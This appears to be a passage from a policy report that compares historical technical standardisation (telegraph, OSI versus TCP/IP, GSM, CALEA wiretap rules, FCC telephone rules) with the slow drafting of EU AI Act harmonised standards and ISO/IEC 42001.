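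The railway cases offer mixed evidence on when to standardise. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability*, argue for early agreement on AI definitions and measurements because incompatible systems are harder to reconcile once they are established. Britain's broad gauge supports their argument, but Canada's does not. They also warn of a more recent case, a 2007 EU directive on environmental data that fixed formats for static datasets, which then worked badly with live sensors. Early choices are safer if they are easy to reverse, as the southern gauge was. Changing the layout of an AI test report should be easy, but changing the test itself may make years of results impossible to compare, and developers who have trained their models to pass the old test will have a reason to resist.

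Long deadlines make less sense for AI than they did for railways. Railways had to refit more than a million cars after 1893, which took over seven years. An AI developer can adopt a new test in weeks, and may replace its model several times before a deadline that long expires.

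## Telecommunications standards: network protocols, mobile phones and wiretap rules

Telegraph wires used to stop at national borders, so clerks had to write out each message and pass it to the office on the other side. In 1865 delegates from twenty states met in Paris and agreed on a common code, common operating rules and a way to share the fees. Faveri and colleagues credit the timing, because telegraph networks were still growing and incompatible systems had not become entrenched. It also helped that most European states owned their telegraphs and could carry out the agreement themselves. The delegates could also build on rules that smaller groups of states had been working out since 1850.

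The union they founded is now the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. In the 1970s its committee on telephone and telegraph standards, known by the French initials CCITT, had to decide how computers should send data to one another, and agreement was much harder this time.

### How OSI lost to the internet

Computers need shared rules, called protocols, to exchange data. By the early 1970s researchers knew how to break a message into packets, send them through a network and reassemble them at the other end, but they disagreed about how much the network should do. In a "virtual circuit", the network sets up a connection in advance and keeps the packets in order, much as a telephone exchange connects a call. In a "datagram" network, each packet travels separately and the computers at either end deal with any that go missing. IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies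 preferred virtual circuits, which resembled how they already worked.

The historian Andrew Russell's *OSI*, in IEEE Spectrum, describes how an international group of researchers agreed on a datagram protocol in 1975 and submitted it to CCITT, whose telephone engineers rejected it as risky and untested. A year later CCITT published a standard for virtual circuits. The researchers' chairman, Vint Cerf, resigned and joined ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. He and Robert Kahn directed a small community of ARPA contractors working on TCP/IP, the protocols that now run the internet.

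Many of the others turned to ISO, which in 1977 set up a committee on Open Systems Interconnection, or OSI. They wanted computers from different makers to communicate with each other, so that IBM and the telephone monopolies could not control the market. The committee divided the job into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to email and other applications at the top, and different groups wrote standards for each layer. Dozens of delegates from ten countries came to the first full meeting in 1978, and most had a business or a favourite project to protect.

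The telephone engineers soon joined the project and brought the old dispute with them. The committee settled it by including both designs, which made the standards longer but left the designs incompatible. OSI's transport standard, for example, came in five classes. The simplest relied on the network to deliver every packet in order, while the most elaborate detected missing packets and sent them again. A European computer that used the simplest class over virtual circuits could not exchange data directly with an American one that used the most elaborate class over datagrams, although both followed OSI. Governments and large companies had to write further documents, called profiles, specifying which options they wanted.

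Simcoe's work on committees allows for this kind of compromise by addition. It counts as over-specification because one workable design would have met the goal of letting computers communicate. The committee also wrote detailed rules for functions that few people had yet built or needed, so much of the text was out of date by the time products appeared. Even the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply" drew complaints. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, one of OSI's supporters, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation.

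Governments backed OSI heavily. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government outside the United States opposed the internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology. In 1988 the US Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy computers that supported OSI from August 1990. The order was more reasonable than it now looks, since the internet's government-funded backbone did not allow commercial traffic until 1992. But agencies needed networks before good OSI products existed, so they kept using TCP/IP. The government dropped the requirement in 1995 because, as with Ada, a purchasing rule could not make up for a shortage of good products.

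The US government, however, paid for TCP/IP's design and subsidised researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its own network, so contractors who wanted to stay connected had to switch. That was a mandate too, but it applied to a few hundred computers and the software already worked. Companies could also read and use the internet standards for free, while ISO sold paper copies of the OSI standards.

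Internet engineers tested protocols before standardising them, a principle they called "rough consensus and running code". For years the IETF, whose later delays Simcoe measured, would not advance a protocol to the middle stage of standardisation until at least two independent teams had built versions that worked together. This gave the teams a good chance of finding any ambiguous or unnecessary rules. Faveri and colleagues treat this approach as the reason TCP/IP won.

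The standards process was probably only one of several reasons OSI lost to TCP/IP. In *OSI*, a reply to Russell's article, the internet engineer Chiappa (2013) called the history accurate but thought it dwelt too much on the standards process. TCP/IP had a head start, and people would rather join the network that already has the most users. If Chiappa is right, a much better OSI standard that arrived as late might also have lost.

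TCP/IP's designers also allowed for too few addresses, about 4.3 billion, which is fewer than one per person. In 1992 some of the internet's leaders suggested borrowing an OSI protocol with longer addresses, and hundreds of engineers protested until the leaders lost their posts. The engineers wrote their own replacement, which carried about 1 per cent of internet traffic by 2013. Parts of OSI survived. The certificates that let a browser check a website's identity come from a standard that CCITT and ISO wrote for OSI's directory of users.

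### GSM and its American rivals

Western Europe's first mobile phones used half a dozen incompatible analogue systems, so most stopped working at the border. In 1982 the continent's telephone administrations, nearly all of them state monopolies, began work on a common digital system, later called GSM. They tested competing prototypes in Paris in 1986. France and Germany wanted a different radio design from the rest but accepted the majority's choice the next year. Operators from thirteen countries then signed an agreement to build GSM networks, and European law reserved a band of frequencies for them. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute, a new consensus body, took over the technical work in 1989, and the first networks opened in the early 1990s.

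GSM's specification ran to thousands of pages, so length alone cannot explain why OSI failed. GSM used one radio design, chosen after several were tested, and had buyers waiting. Much of the specification described how phones and the parts of a network should communicate, leaving manufacturers free to design the equipment itself.

In the United States, the telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had required every analogue network to use the same standard, but it let operators choose their own digital technology. Of the four they chose, three, including GSM, have phones take turns on a frequency. The fourth, CDMA, lets many phones transmit at once and separates them with codes. *Standards in wireless telephone networks*, by Gandal, Salant and Waverman, contrasts this market approach with Europe's mandate.

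The two sides of the Atlantic had therefore swapped policies between one generation of phones and the next. Rounded ITU figures for mobile subscriptions per 100 people show what happened to adoption:

| Country | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | 39 |
| Germany | 5 | 59 |
| France | 2 | 49 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 74 |
| Sweden | 23 | 72 |

In 1995, when analogue phones were still common, the United States was ahead of the large European countries in mobile phone adoption. Sweden, which had shared an analogue standard with its Nordic neighbours since 1981, was further ahead. By 2000 the United States had fallen behind all four European countries. This pattern fits the idea that a common standard speeds adoption. The economists Harald Gruber and Frank Verboven compared countries around the world and found that analogue phones also spread faster where there was a common standard.

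But the European and American markets differed in other ways. Europeans paid nothing to receive a mobile call in their own country, while Americans usually paid for incoming calls, which made mobile phones less attractive to people who rarely made calls. Prepaid phones took off much earlier in Europe. American landlines offered cheap or free local calls, so Americans had less reason to replace them. Subscriptions also measure only one kind of success, since Americans who did have mobile phones talked on them for far longer each month.

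GSM customers could travel across Europe with one phone, whereas Americans with digital phones might travel somewhere with only incompatible digital networks. American customers who changed operator also often had to buy a new phone. Many American phones could fall back on the old analogue system, which the FCC required the main cellular operators to keep running until 2008. So even the market approach depended on an earlier government standard for much of its coverage.

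Bach (2000), in *International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks*, argues that the mandate for a single standard gave Europe's manufacturers a market large enough for economies of scale and helped them become world leaders. The American approach allowed Qualcomm, then a small Californian company, to persuade some operators to try CDMA, an unproven technology that fitted more calls into the same frequencies. The main third-generation (3G) standards, including Europe's, used versions of CDMA.

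Economists disagree about which of these benefits matters more. Supporters of a mandate emphasise compatibility, lower prices from mass production and the ease of changing operator. Supporters of competition reply that a company has more reason to improve its own standard than one it shares with rivals, and that regulators may choose the wrong technology. Evidence from one generation can't settle this. Europe had the benefits of GSM in the 1990s and then adopted CDMA, the best idea from the American experiment. If the United States had also imposed a standard in 1990, CDMA might have taken much longer to prove itself.

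The European method worked less well for 3G. According to *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015), Europe and Japan hoped to build a single 3G design on GSM, upgrade it at a predictable pace and use one global frequency band, but the plan fizzled. European law also reserved the original band for GSM until 2009, years after newer systems could have used it better. For 4G, nearly all operators in Europe and the United States adopted the same standard without a mandate, because by then they all wanted the same phones.

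### Wiretap rules that industry wrote first

By the early 1990s, new telephone features were interfering with court-approved surveillance. The FBI told Congress of 183 cases in which technical problems had prevented a full wiretap or a record of the numbers a suspect called. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which required telephone companies to build networks that police could tap with proper authority. The act described the necessary capabilities in general terms and forbade law enforcement agencies to dictate equipment design.

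*United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains how the Act divided the work of setting standards. The industry could write a technical standard in consultation with police, regulators and consumers. The law treated companies that followed it as compliant, a protection known as a "safe harbour". Otherwise they risked fines of up to $10,000 a day. Anyone who thought the standard deficient could ask the FCC to set requirements instead. The FCC had to use cost-effective methods, protect privacy, limit the effect on household telephone bills, encourage new technology and allow a reasonable time to comply.

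The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), an accredited standards body, published the standard in December 1997 after long negotiations with the FBI. It was more exact than the Act in one important respect. Congress had required companies to supply "call-identifying information" about a call's origin, direction, destination and termination, but had not defined those terms. The committee defined each as a telephone number.

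The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the FCC to remove two items from the industry standard, including the reporting of the nearest antenna at the start and end of each mobile call. The Justice Department and the FBI wanted to add nine capabilities, known as the "punch list". The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) kept the whole standard and added six of the nine.

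One of the six requirements was that companies report every digit a suspect dialled after a call connected. Some callers first dial a long-distance company and then the number they want, so police would otherwise miss the real destination. But callers also dial digits to enter a bank account number or renew a prescription. Police could record telephone numbers just by certifying that the information was relevant to an investigation, whereas they needed a warrant based on probable cause to listen to a conversation. The technical requirement therefore affected how much private information police might obtain under the weaker test.

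In August 2000 the D.C. Circuit struck down four of the additions, the only ones anyone had challenged. The court held that the FCC had failed to explain its decision, not that the Act forbade the additions. The agency had stretched words such as "origin" to cover call-waiting tones and people on hold, but had never said what was wrong with the industry's definitions. Congress had given industry "the first crack" at the standard, and the FCC could not override industry's version without identifying a deficiency.

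The FCC had also used an estimate from manufacturers that the core standard would bring them $916 million and the punch list another $414 million. It called this extra cost "not so exorbitant". When a judge asked whether an increase twice as large would have been too much, the FCC's lawyer replied, "I suppose it is a line-drawing exercise." On bank account numbers and similar information, the lawyer could point only to "a little bit of hand wringing and worrying". The court upheld the antenna requirement because the FCC had explained how it fitted the Act and recognised that police would need more than the weaker kind of order to use it.

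In April 2002 the FCC's *Order on Remand* (2002) restored all four additions and gave companies until 30 June to comply, nine months after the original deadline. Court review had led the FCC to explain its reasons more fully and delay the requirements, but not to change them. By then, more than seven years had passed since the Act. The industry had spent about three of those years producing its standard, and the petitions, the FCC's decisions and the lawsuit had taken most of the rest.

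The safe harbour gave the industry a strong reason to finish the standard, and police and privacy groups could both complain to the FCC, which had the power to correct it. Their main complaints were about how much surveillance the standard should allow, not that it was too vague, and a committee of telephone engineers had no special competence to decide how much to allow.

The arguments also focused much more on what companies should give to police than on keeping others out. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies, and some of the hackers reportedly reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA already required companies to secure their networks against such intrusions, but it withdrew the ruling that November, after a change of leadership. A regulator can act quickly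 after a failure, but the next administration may soon reverse its decision.

### Telephone rules that changed hands

The FCC eventually gave up its own technical rules for telephone equipment. The Bell System's manufacturing arm had once made almost every American telephone. In the 1970s the FCC let customers connect other companies' equipment to the network if it met detailed rules known as Part 68. These were meant to prevent electric shocks to telephone workers, damage to telephone companies' equipment, billing faults and worse service for other callers.

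The FCC's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001) replaced about 130 pages of these rules with a few pages of principles. Equipment still must not cause the listed harms, but ANSI-accredited standards bodies now write the technical criteria. An industry council, the Administrative Council for Terminal Attachments (ACTA), publishes the criteria without deciding their content. The FCC presumes they are valid unless someone appeals. It also stopped approving products, so manufacturers either go to a private certifier or declare that their products comply.

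According to the FCC's *Supporting Statement* (2026), the arrangement still works this way, and the FCC will consider a disputed criterion from scratch if someone petitions it. Because the same government rules passed to private bodies, this case is closer to a controlled comparison than Ada and C are.

Revisions became frequent. ACTA's *Archived Technical Criteria* lists nine technical texts between June 2001 and July 2007, not counting those on labels and plugs. Several dealt with new kinds of DSL, which carries broadband over telephone wires. The pace then slowed as the technology matured. ACTA's *Documents* lists a new edition in 2009 and additions in 2012, 2015 and 2016.

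The technical detail moved into private documents and did not shrink. TIA's *Telecommunications Telephone Terminal Equipment Technical Requirements for Connection of Terminal Equipment* (2002) has 178 pages. The 2009 edition has 203, perhaps because it covers many more kinds of DSL. These page counts aren't directly comparable with the FCC's 130 because the page formats differ, but nothing suggests that TIA wanted a short or vague standard.

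The FCC kept a few technical rules, including those that make telephones loud enough for people with hearing loss. The old volume test pressed the handset tightly against a measuring device, although a real ear doesn't form a perfect seal. It also measured each telephone against its own normal volume, so two models with the same score could differ in loudness. By 2012 a TIA committee had written a better test, which used a dummy head and torso and compared the sound with that of a person talking one metre away.

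On 25 October 2012, TIA asked the FCC to adopt the new test (TIA, 2018). The FCC agreed in October 2017 and made the test compulsory for new telephones from February 2020 (FCC, *Hearing Aid Compatibility Standards*, 2018), more than seven years after the request. By contrast, ACTA adopted the 2009 edition of the network rules six weeks after TIA published it, and the previous edition expired about eighteen months later.

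The comparison is a little unfair to the FCC, which used the same decision to extend the rules to internet telephones and to require suitable volume on mobile phones. TIA had improved the test for landline telephones but was much less keen on the new requirement for mobile phones. TIA and the mobile industry's association disputed the surveys behind it, and TIA also said that users could already adjust their phones to a comfortable level. The FCC found no good evidence for this and estimated that the requirement would help 13.9 million people.

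For mobile phones, the FCC set the general requirement, left a standards body to write the test, and allowed a year for finishing and adopting it. When an industry task force later tried the test on real phones, none passed, and in 2023 the FCC temporarily accepted a weaker version. The standards body seems to have repeated the mistake made with OSI, publishing the details before finding out whether they worked.

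Regulators can also leave outdated rules in place. Until 2025, the FCC kept some rules that applied only to telephones that no one had made in the United States or imported since 1991.

It is harder to tell whether the transferred rules protected the network as well as before. ACTA (2005), in a letter to the FCC's new chairman, praised its own efficiency and described its online filing system, but gave no figures on network harm. Little probably went wrong, because the telephone companies paid for any damage that badly made telephones did to the network, and they helped write the standards. The FCC relied on this shared interest when it handed the rules over. It kept the rules on hearing loss, which protected people who had less influence over manufacturers. AI safety tests are more like the rules it kept, because many of the people a dangerous model could harm have no seat on the standards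 committee.

### Less famous standards

GSM alone gives too favourable a picture of European mandates. MAC, a European standard of the same period that is less well remembered, went badly. In 1986 European law required satellite broadcasters to use MAC, a family of television systems that was supposed to lead to European high-definition television. Broadcasters found ways around the law, and few viewers bought the equipment. In 1993 the EU gave up on the high-definition version, which was partly analogue, after American companies had shown that television could be fully digital. Much the same institutions had backed a single standard in both cases, for much the same reasons, but with MAC they chose the wrong technology.

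OSI likewise makes committees look worse than they are. The first Wi-Fi standard, from 1997, took a volunteer committee about seven years and included three incompatible ways of sending data, two by radio and one by infrared, much as OSI had included both datagrams and virtual circuits. But later editions built on one of the radio methods, an industry group tested that products worked together, and Wi-Fi spread around the world. Including rival options was therefore not enough to make a standard fail, and OSI might have recovered from its compromises if TCP/IP had not already been available and free.

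These histories also complicate the advice to agree on standards early. The telegraph convention of 1865 and OSI were both early, but the convention's delegates mostly extended rules that some states already used, while OSI's committees wrote rules for networks that hardly anyone had built.

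## How consensus bodies are writing AI standards

The ISO/IEC committee on AI was at less risk of standardising untried technology than OSI's committees were, because its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, specifies how to manage AI, not how to build or test it. Europe's standards bodies have a harder job because the EU's AI Act requires certain AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and they have to work out what a company must do to comply.

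### The international management standard

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a process standard for organisations that develop, sell or use AI. To comply, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and decide how to handle those risks. It must also consider how each system could affect individuals and society, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from, and the organisation may leave one out if it explains why. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

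The standard doesn't set a minimum level of performance. One control covers testing, but the organisation chooses the tests and the criteria for using them. Suppose one company allows its chatbot to give dangerous instructions once in a thousand attempts and another allows it once in a million. Both could be certified if they followed the required steps. That isn't necessarily a fault in a management standard, since two auditors can probably agree on whether a company has a policy and follows it. But the certificate doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe.

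The same committee is developing a series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119. In 2025 it published an overview of how to test AI systems, as a Technical Specification rather than a full standard. A part on red-teaming was still in preparation then. Other ISO/IEC texts cover measuring how well a system classifies things or handles language. These can make results comparable, but they don't set a minimum acceptable result.

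The EU prefers to use international standards where they fit its laws, but the European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act. In a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the Commission said the two differed fundamentally over the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of a management system. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. In the AI Act, it combines the probability of harm with its severity. A company that sells software for screening job applicants might accept a small risk of unfair rejections because its own losses would be small, whereas the Act's definition covers harm to the applicants.

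Other international standards have fared better. According to 24 Chasa's *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, Chinese officials announced in November 2026 that the EU had adopted a Chinese-led international standard on data quality for AI. However, a European standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

### From a legal duty to a presumption

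The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. (General-purpose models have a separate code of practice.) The duty to run a quality management system, the first to get its own harmonised standard, shows how the mechanism works:

1. Article 17 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to have written procedures for matters such as testing, data management and reporting serious incidents.
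2. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard on the subject. The European Commission lists quality management as one of ten areas it requested, along with risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.
3. Experts in a joint committee, JTC 21, write the draft. They join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote.
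4. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies vote at this stage and normally again on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the result against the Act and its own request.
6. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal.
7. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

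A member state or the European Parliament can still object after the sixth step, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. Providers may also demonstrate compliance without following the standard. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that without a standard, each provider has to invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors have little basis for comparing these proofs.

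### Promised dates and real ones

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks for the standards by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC say they will not be ready until 2026 |
| Mid-2025 | The Commission issues a new request with a deadline of August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure and aim for the last quarter of 2026 |
| January 2026 | The enquiry on quality management ends, while six other main standards are still working drafts |
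| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The Commission announces the citation of the quality management standard |

The deadlines come from *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to member states by the Council of the European Union. Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* gives the original target as August 2025, but the standards missed that date too.

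Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement of the first of them, EN 18286, to 19 October 2026, about eighteen months after the original deadline. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's survey from early December, describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the Act, and it was apparently still the only one. It covers how a provider organises its work. The standards that deal most directly with whether a system is safe, including those on risk management, robustness and cybersecurity, were among the six still in working draft in January.

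The first request was hardly realistic. The Commission made it before the Act was final, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal only in July 2024, nine months before the deadline. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports the Commission's estimate that a European standard takes six years on average. EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from request to citation, so the committee was fairly quick by that measure, at least with the standard that had the most existing practice to draw on.

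Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, says the delay arose because the committee is unusually large and diverse, it has limited resources, and the Commission wanted standards in areas where there was no established practice to write down. According to the presentation to member states, many of the experts had also never drafted a standard.

But new technology can't be the whole explanation, because Smith also describes a European cement standard that has been under revision for more than a decade. Radio equipment is a closer precedent. Until 2025, some of its cybersecurity requirements had no harmonised standards, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment.

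### The shortcuts of October 2025

In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC intervened in JTC 21's work in three ways, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). They first stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. In mid-October they asked it to have small groups of already active experts finish the most delayed texts. They also allowed it to publish a standard after a successful enquiry, without the final vote.

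These decisions came amid a wider dispute. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated arguments among the committee's hundreds of experts over working methods, participation and governance. Smith saw a conflict between meeting the Act's deadline, then August 2026, and producing sound standards with broad support.

The case that the shortcuts undermined consensus is stronger for the treatment of comments than for skipping the final vote. ISO and IEC also skip that vote when a text has had no technical changes since the enquiry. But CEN and CENELEC explained in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* that if they skipped the vote, they would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next edition. An expert could therefore find a serious mistake, explain it properly and still see the standard published with the mistake in it. If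 the Commission then cited the standard, companies could rely on the faulty text until a new edition replaced it.

In effect, the boards postponed the duty to answer objections. The small drafting group also has an advantage over everyone else because the working groups receive its six drafts only "for information and final comments".

CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups. Every draft would still go through a public enquiry open to all. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of secrecy, and national bodies could still vote down a bad draft, but these safeguards do less to protect a minority with a good technical point.

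The measures did not produce quick results for every text. In late 2025, CEN-CENELEC expected the risk management draft to reach the enquiry stage soon (*The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*), but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported that it had not done so by early 2026.

### The law waits for the committee

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), the rules would have applied some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and by a final date at the latest.

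Parliament and the member states kept the delay but dropped its link to the standards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the resulting regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules would have applied. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys, whether or not the standards are finished.

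Fixed dates give the committee better incentives, because a company that holds up a standard may have to comply without one. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules would have depended on the standards, so a company that wanted to put off compliance would have had a reason to prolong the drafting, at least until the final date. In the committee models of Farrell, Saloner and Simcoe, every member loses something by waiting, but under the proposal a company could have gained from it.

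The delay will also have lasting effects. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although separate provisions cover systems meant for public authorities. Each extra month therefore lets more systems qualify for the exemption. A similar exemption in Britain's gauge law let the broad gauge survive for another 46 years. The exemption should matter less for AI, because developers change their products much more often than railways changed their track, but a company might also avoid a useful redesign to stay exempt.

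### A backstop that the Commission has left alone

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications instead of waiting for a harmonised standard. These specifications create the same presumption of conformity. The Commission may adopt them only if it expects no suitable standard to be cited within a reasonable time and the standards bodies have refused a request, missed the deadline, or delivered something that departs from the request or does too little for fundamental rights. A provider that does not follow the specifications has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

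When the first deadline passed, the Commission set another. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay but had no plans for common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. No common specification for AI appears to have followed. In October 2026 the Commission proposed to clarify when it could use such specifications across EU law, as part of a reform meant to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four.

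The drawbar deadline of 1893 left the American railways much less room for delay, but a regulator can pick a drawbar height even if it knows little about railways. If the Commission took over from JTC 21, its officials would have to decide how to test systems that screen job applicants, control machinery or read medical scans, and they would face the same lack of established methods. The Commission used about a dozen officials just to review the drafts in February 2025. Its threat to take over may not have been very credible, and the committee's members probably knew that.

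The Commission has influenced the standards in other ways. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge studied its relations with the standards bodies through documents, events and ten research interviews, many of them off the record. They describe tactics ranging from funding and persuasion to withdrawing support. They find that the Commission has been exceptionally active in working groups on AI, especially on fundamental rights. The Commission describes a more modest role, saying that its seven officials registered as observers monitored the work and helped experts understand the law.

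These accounts are compatible, because an official who will later help decide whether to cite a standard can influence it without a vote. JTC 21 is therefore less independent than its rules suggest. Hennessy and Mügge warn that too much interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards. But early comments from the Commission may save the committee from finishing a text that the Commission would reject.

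### What "robust" leaves open

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It contains no measures or thresholds. The government therefore wrote the vaguest text in the process and left the committee to supply the detail.

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) ask what a provider would need to know before it could test for robustness. At the time, Europe had adopted only one international text on the subject, a technical report on neural networks that surveys possible methods. The report describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no real system could do. Tamponi and colleagues divide the problem into which aspect of performance has to stay stable and what kinds of change it has to withstand.

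An invented example shows why the first question matters. A hospital system looks for tumours in 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumour and 900 do not. Its developer tests it with the usual scanner and then with a new one:

| | Usual scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found, out of 100 | 95 | 75 |
| Healthy scans wrongly flagged, out of 900 | 45 | 27 |
| Correct answers, out of 1,000 | 950 | 948 |

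The share of correct answers (accuracy) hardly changes, but missed tumours rise from 5 to 25, so a developer who measured only accuracy could call the system robust. The technical report lists both accuracy and the share of tumours found (recall) among its measures, and a provider could use either. The right choice depends on which mistakes do more harm. Tamponi and colleagues suggest that a shop looking for thieves might accept false alarms to catch most thieves, while a video filter for children should block some harmless videos if that keeps harmful ones out.

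The second question is just as open. A developer could add random noise to the images, vary the radiation dose, or include larger patients. A system might pass one of these tests and fail another. Deliberate attacks matter a great deal for a self-driving car but perhaps very little for a model that forecasts the spread of a virus. Even after choosing the measure and the test, somebody has to decide how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

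The Commission wants less freedom than this. In its checklist for harmonised standards, it asks for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for reproducible tests that can objectively show compliance. When it applied the checklist to JTC 21's drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems it found was the "level of granularity" of the technical requirements. It did not tell the Ombudsman whether the requirements were too detailed or too general, but given the checklist, too general is more likely.

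A committee would over-specify if it chose one measure and one threshold for every high-risk system, even though this could satisfy the checklist. Bisconti and Galisai explain that a rate of missed cases acceptable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to specify the types of test, the records and the way to report uncertainty, while standards for each sector set the thresholds. For example, a general standard might require a test on unfamiliar data, and a medical one would set the proportion of tumours the system must find.

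Tamponi and colleagues also propose general standards with more specific ones for each field, but are less confident that the current programme will produce them. JTC 21 was still concentrating on general standards, although the Commission had recognised in its request that some sectors might need their own. Tamponi and colleagues would add a shared repository of tests and good practice, to which providers could contribute new methods. This could keep the details up to date without revising the whole standard. However, somebody independent would have to choose what goes into the repository, because providers have a reason to suggest tests that their own systems pass.

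Both proposals leave the hardest decisions to sector standards that committees would still have to write. If each standard took the usual six years, the first would be finished long after the rules start to apply. Until then, a provider would have a clear procedure to follow but would set many of its own pass marks, and critics argue that this leaves companies to regulate themselves.

The draft on risk management has a similar gap. According to Nannini and colleagues, one requirement is that a provider consider how autonomous its system is, and how far it adapts during use, when identifying the characteristics that affect risk. Taken alone, this requirement provides no way to measure autonomy and sets no limit on it for a given task. An inspector could check that the provider had considered the question but would have trouble proving that it had reached the wrong answer. The final text may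 be more exact, since other clauses were confidential and still open to change.

The drafts may also have become outdated before publication. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, give attackers new opportunities. Security researchers have catalogued many of these attacks, but Nannini and colleagues found that this work appeared too late for the cybersecurity draft and was missing from the working documents of January 2026. By the end of 2026, agents could do a day's skilled programming on their own. A standard that named every known attack would need constant revision, while one that only required protection against "relevant attacks" would last longer but give providers less guidance.

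### Who is on the committee

JTC 21 has hundreds of experts, who come from 35 countries by Smith's count. It is hard to find out whom they work for. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that most of them came from industry. A year later the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half.

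The membership may have changed, but the evidence for the second claim is also weaker than it seems. It comes from a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 sent out in March 2025, and the Commission acknowledged that it had no official statistics. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. "Independent" could also cover consultants with corporate clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory demanded, among other things, that consultants name their clients. It would be impossible to check whether JTC 21 meets ANSI's one-third limit for safety committees.

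EU law also recognises four organisations that speak for small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, and all four follow the work. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for quality management and risk management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental organisation mostly observes. The EU pays for much of their participation. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and the trade unions' organisation €366,000, which has to cover far more than AI. Cheit's study of safety committees suggests that the number of seats matters less than whether someone on the committee has both the knowledge and a reason to insist on safety.

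The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that the work is highly technical and that companies are the main users of the standards. These are good reasons to have developers on the committee, but weaker reasons to let them decide how much risk a job applicant should bear, which is not a technical question.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025) records that an inquiry opened that September. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which would make the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents public. It relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court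 treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them.

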